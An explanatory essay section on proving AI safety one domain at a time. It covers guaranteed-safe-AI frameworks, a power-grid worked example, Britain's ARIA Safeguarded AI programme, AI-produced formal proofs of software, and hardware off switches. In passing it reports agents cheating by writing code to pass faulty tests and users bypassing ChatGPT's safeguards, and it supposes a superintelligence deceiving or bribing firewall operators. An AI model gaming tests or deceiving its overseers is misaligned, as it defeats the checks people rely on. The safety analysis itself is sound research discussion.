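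## Proving safety one domain at a time

MIRI's mathematical work on stable goals met a serious problem years before the institute began calling for an international ban. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. An AI that rewrites itself needs to know that its successor will reason correctly. If the successor uses the same system of proof, the AI would have to prove that everything provable in that system is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out, because a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then every rewrite would weaken its reasoning. MIRI's researchers found partial solutions, but none that anyone could use to build an AI.

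MIRI started a new and mostly secret research programme in 2017, and said in 2020 that the programme had largely failed. MIRI (2024) explained that its first objective since 2023 had been policy. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far more about what they were building. MIRI thought governments might act because public discussion of extinction risk had improved.

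Other researchers still demand proof, but they want to prove limited safety properties of AI systems one area of use at a time, rather than prove that the goals of one all-powerful system are correct. One can call this approach staged provable safety.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe the approach most fully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call it "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three parts.

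The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings. Given the current situation and an action the AI proposes, it gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or at least their range. The safety specification describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, or how likely a bad outcome is allowed to be. The verifier takes the AI (or one of its outputs), the world model and the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can check. At best, the certificate is a proof that the AI will always meet the specification if the world model is right. It may instead be a proven upper limit on the chance of failure.

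Dalrymple and colleagues' approach nearly reverses Yudkowsky's idea that a proof could cover what an AI was trying to do, but not how its actions would turn out. They want proofs about outcomes, relative to a model of the world, and don't need to know what the AI is trying to do. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier has to approve what it does.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

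| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the property must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
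| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 5: automated tests that also use the system's internal states to search for failures | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, people know how much of the range of possible situations remains untested, and at Level 9 they have a proven limit on the chance of failure. Designers can mix levels within one system, such as by modelling its sensors much more rigorously than the people it deals with. Staged provable safety can start with a Level 3 specification, whereas the build-first plan needed something close to Level 7 because its AI would have power over everything people care about.

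Engineering history is part of the case for going beyond tests. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures. AI developers are still mostly at the testing stage. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

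### Balancing a power grid

Britain's power grid shows what such a guarantee contains. It runs at about 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than generators supply and rises when they use less. Suppose an AI corrects the balance once a second by charging or discharging large batteries.

A very simple world model needs three quantities. Let x be the difference between the actual frequency and 50 hertz, u the power in gigawatts that the AI adds (negative if it absorbs power), and w any unexpected surplus or shortage, for instance because a power station has failed. Then

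x(next) = x + 0.1(u + w), where w is always between −1 and 1.

So a shortage of one gigawatt lowers the frequency by a tenth of a hertz each second. The specification requires that x always stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

An unexpected event can move the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz in the next second, so the grid is safe if the AI's action keeps x + 0.1u between −0.4 and 0.4. At 50.5 hertz, the batteries must absorb at least one gigawatt. At 50 hertz, the AI may add or absorb up to four gigawatts. If the frequency starts within its limits and every action passes this check, it will still be within them a second later. The same reasoning applies to each following second, so the frequency stays within its limits for as long as the model holds.

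The AI could be a huge neural network. Its designers might prove in advance that it never proposes an action that fails the check, or they might put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the batteries to test each action as it comes. If an action fails, a backup controller takes over. The backup could absorb two gigawatts for every hertz above 50 and supply two for every hertz below. That rule turns x + 0.1u into 0.8x, which never goes beyond 0.4.

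A real grid has thousands of connected machines, too many for anyone to write down such a short check. For systems of this kind, Ammann suggests using "neural certificates" in *Safeguarded AI*. One type is a learned version of a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height always falls, we know the ball must settle at the bottom without calculating its path. An AI can do the harder job of searching for a suitable function, and a small, trusted program can then check it.

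Even in the simple example, the proof leaves out a lot. The model doesn't track the batteries' charge, but a long shortage would drain them, and the AI could then no longer do what the proof assumes. Hackers might falsify the frequency readings. If the AI could also disconnect customers, it could meet the specification by blacking out a town whenever demand rose, which is a small example of the specification gap. The designers could fix each of these problems by adding to the model or the specification, but only if they foresaw it.

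The assumption that w never goes beyond one gigawatt might also be false. In August 2019 the operator of Britain's grid was holding enough reserve to cover a loss of about one gigawatt when a lightning strike set off a series of failures that removed nearly 1.9 gigawatts of supply. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. A proof like the one above would have been valid that afternoon but useless, because the loss exceeded the limit it assumed.

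Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want designers to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup when the world model stops matching events. They also calculate that if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step a second and an ε of one in ten million, that lower bound is 99.1 percent for a day but only 4 percent for a year. Designers could approve the AI for one day at a time, which also makes the proof easier. But over 365 consecutive approvals, the bound is again 4 percent, unless the daily checks catch some of the model's errors.

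### Can anyone model the world?

The most serious objection is that grids are unusual and nobody has a formal model of most of what matters. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a very strong claim to the contrary in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wrote that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and that provable safety was the only path to AI that people could be sure of controlling.

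*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects reasons to doubt this. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspects that any AI we could prove safe in the real world would need an impossible amount of computing power.

New physics is probably the lesser worry. Dalrymple and colleagues note that current theories seem completely accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate. But they admit that even perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells. People are even harder to model, and an accurate, understandable model of human behaviour would itself amount to human-level AI.

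One way around this is for the world model to list everything people might do, without predicting which they will choose, and for the verifier to check that the AI is safe in every case. The grid example treats unexpected events this way, since the proof covers every value of w between −1 and 1. The disadvantage is that if the list is too broad, no action can be proved safe. For example, if w could be anything up to 10 gigawatts, it could move the frequency by a hertz in a second, and the verifier would reject every action by the AI.

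Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to model. This doesn't quite follow. An attacker needs to predict only how its chosen plan will play out, and can change course if something goes wrong, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the AI might do. An arsonist, for example, can burn down a house without predicting how the fire will spread from room to room.

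Their other reply is better. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can dispute them. A regulator could read the line about one gigawatt and ask what happens if two power stations fail together. This is an advantage over an AI that has only passed a lot of tests. But making this reply also means accepting that a guarantee is only as good as its model, a more modest position than Tegmark and Omohundro took in 2023. The model may be very good for a grid, a chip or a program, but there is no reason yet to think that anyone could write one for a superintelligence acting across the whole world.

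### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has tried to put the framework into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme originally directed by David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author. The programme has run since mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

The first plan was for ARIA to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in risky settings under mathematical guarantees, which would help persuade the world to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI, and a third would apply the results to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers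 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British research teams were working on applications by April 2025. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains.

Then AI improved faster than the plan allowed for. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team for the £18 million, but he now thought it would probably choose nobody, because AI companies would soon produce most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the plan and moved the money into tools.

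ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as grids, and concentrated on cybersecurity. The gatekeeper was supposed to be a safer alternative to letting anyone talk to a powerful model directly. ARIA explained that this plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, which it says events have now falsified.

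Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. It now aims to protect what powerful AI might attack rather than to restrain the AI. Grid balancing, supply chains and medical devices remain possible later applications.

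ARIA is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They cover software ranging from programs that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's favourite idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to rely on dedicated wires and now often use the internet. For new applicants, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team of defenders, whose products then face a team of attackers with AI tools. The projects run in eight-week sprints so that ARIA can keep raising its targets as AI improves, according to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

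Choosing software has good precedent. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, put software with proven security properties into real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. Larger programs needed far more work from specialists, a difficulty that AI has begun to remove.

### What cheap proofs change

In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to check it. A group of mathematicians had been working since 2024 on a version that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11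 days and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries, in work Anthropic did with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. The researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Testing could not have established this, because there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs of that length.

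The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each instruction in a typical program. Nobody will ever read them, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to seeing that it is a needle. Checking also lets people use proofs from an AI they don't trust. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated by writing code designed to pass a faulty test, but cheating is much harder when the code needs a proof that covers every possible case.

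If proofs were easy to produce, they could significantly change the balance between attack and defence, because a single proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that attackers might have exploited. If verified software made it harder for any one AI to cause a catastrophe, the world could survive more failures by individual developers, and the case for a single dominant AI would be weaker.

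But the libraries were good candidates, because almost everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash and the existing tests already encoded that requirement. The specification was also weak, since a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard, but most software has no such standard.

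The world model was narrow too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out that the guarantees cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries, on a modelled RISC-V computer running Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors, which run different compiled code. A real chip can also malfunction in ways its model doesn't include.

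AI has greatly reduced the work needed for the verifier but left the other two parts, the world model and the specification, nearly as hard as before. Suppose a project needs three years to write and agree on those two parts, and another five for the proof. If the proof took no time, the project would still take three years. Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help by proposing specifications or finding cases where two versions give different results. But an AI that can't fake a proof could still propose a specification that leaves something out, and Ammann's open questions include whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

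None of the 2026 proofs concerns Claude's own goals. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much there, because nobody has yet defined mathematically what it would mean for a neural network to have the right goals.

### Chips that won't run unapproved systems

Developers can still build AI without proving it safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a technical solution is not enough unless people everywhere adopt it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using hardware to require safety proofs. A "provably compliant" chip would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification. That specification might be to run a program only if it comes with a valid safety proof.

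The same method could produce chips that work only in certain places, that stop after a fixed time unless someone renews their permission, or that a regulator can slow down or switch off remotely. Such a chip would detect tampering and erase the secret keys it needs to operate. Designers would start with simple parts such as sensors and memory, prove that each meets its specification, and then combine them into larger systems. They have to begin at the physical level because hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their hardware.

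Some of these specifications are much easier to write than a definition of harm. For example, "This chip stops working after 30 days without a new code" doesn't mention human values or the future of the world. Another proposal is to build DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. These would give some protection even against an unverified AI.

The obvious weakness is that existing chips are not compliant. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip from today is compliant. Only about 8 percent of the stock would be compliant after six weeks, and almost 88 percent after three years. But if software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, as it does now, the old chips could by then do about 256 times as much as they can today. Governments would have to find and replace many of them, and every major chip manufacturer would have to take part.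 A country that made its own unrestricted chips could ignore the scheme.

### If takeoff lasts weeks

All these proposals need time, because engineers have to use a verified system, discover what its model left out, and repeat the process in a harder setting. If each round took one eight-week sprint, a two-year takeoff would allow thirteen rounds, while a six-week takeoff would end before the first was over. Even without a fast takeoff, AI progress made a large part of ARIA's plan obsolete less than two years after the programme published it. The programme is also due to end in late 2027, by which time several forecasters expect AI to have automated AI research.

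Takeoff speed also affects whether proofs become cheaper than tests. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proofs could eventually cost developers less, because most of the expense lies in writing specifications and tools that others can reuse. If those cost 100 units and verifying each system costs 1 more, while thoroughly testing each one costs 10, proofs become cheaper overall with the twelfth system. That would reduce the competitive pressure to skip safety work, but in a very short takeoff developers may not build that many systems.

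Proving safety in stages also requires the world to stay multipolar while the work goes on. If one project gained a decisive strategic advantage after engineers had verified only some power grids and firewalls, those proofs wouldn't cover what its AI did elsewhere. A superintelligence that couldn't break a verified firewall could still bribe or deceive the person who ran it.

Work done before a fast takeoff would still be useful. Verified software would have fewer weaknesses, and a careful project would have better tools. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a mixture of quick, weak methods and slow, strong ones, so that something useful is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives.

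Such a project might then use its verified AI to stop everyone else. Unlike balancing a grid or protecting a firewall, this would require the AI to have a plan for restraining every other developer on Earth. The gatekeeper would need a world model that covered how governments and rival AIs might respond, and somebody would have to specify how much force was acceptable. The project would also need a large enough lead, and it would be making the decision for everyone. In most respects this is the build-first plan again. One difference is that the project would try to prove that a particular plan was safe for a limited time, rather than that the AI's goals were right forever. That is easier to prove, but it still requires a model of the whole world, which is where the staged approach is weakest.

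Compliant chips could also let governments stop a takeoff without building the first superintelligence themselves, if most of the world's AI hardware already had a remote off switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's governance researchers, calls a similar possibility "Off Switch and Halt" and compares it with three alternatives: a US national project that aims for global dominance, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage. An off switch is much simpler to specify than a superintelligence. But before the takeoff began, governments would have to agree on who could use it, and manufacturers would have to install it in millions of chips.
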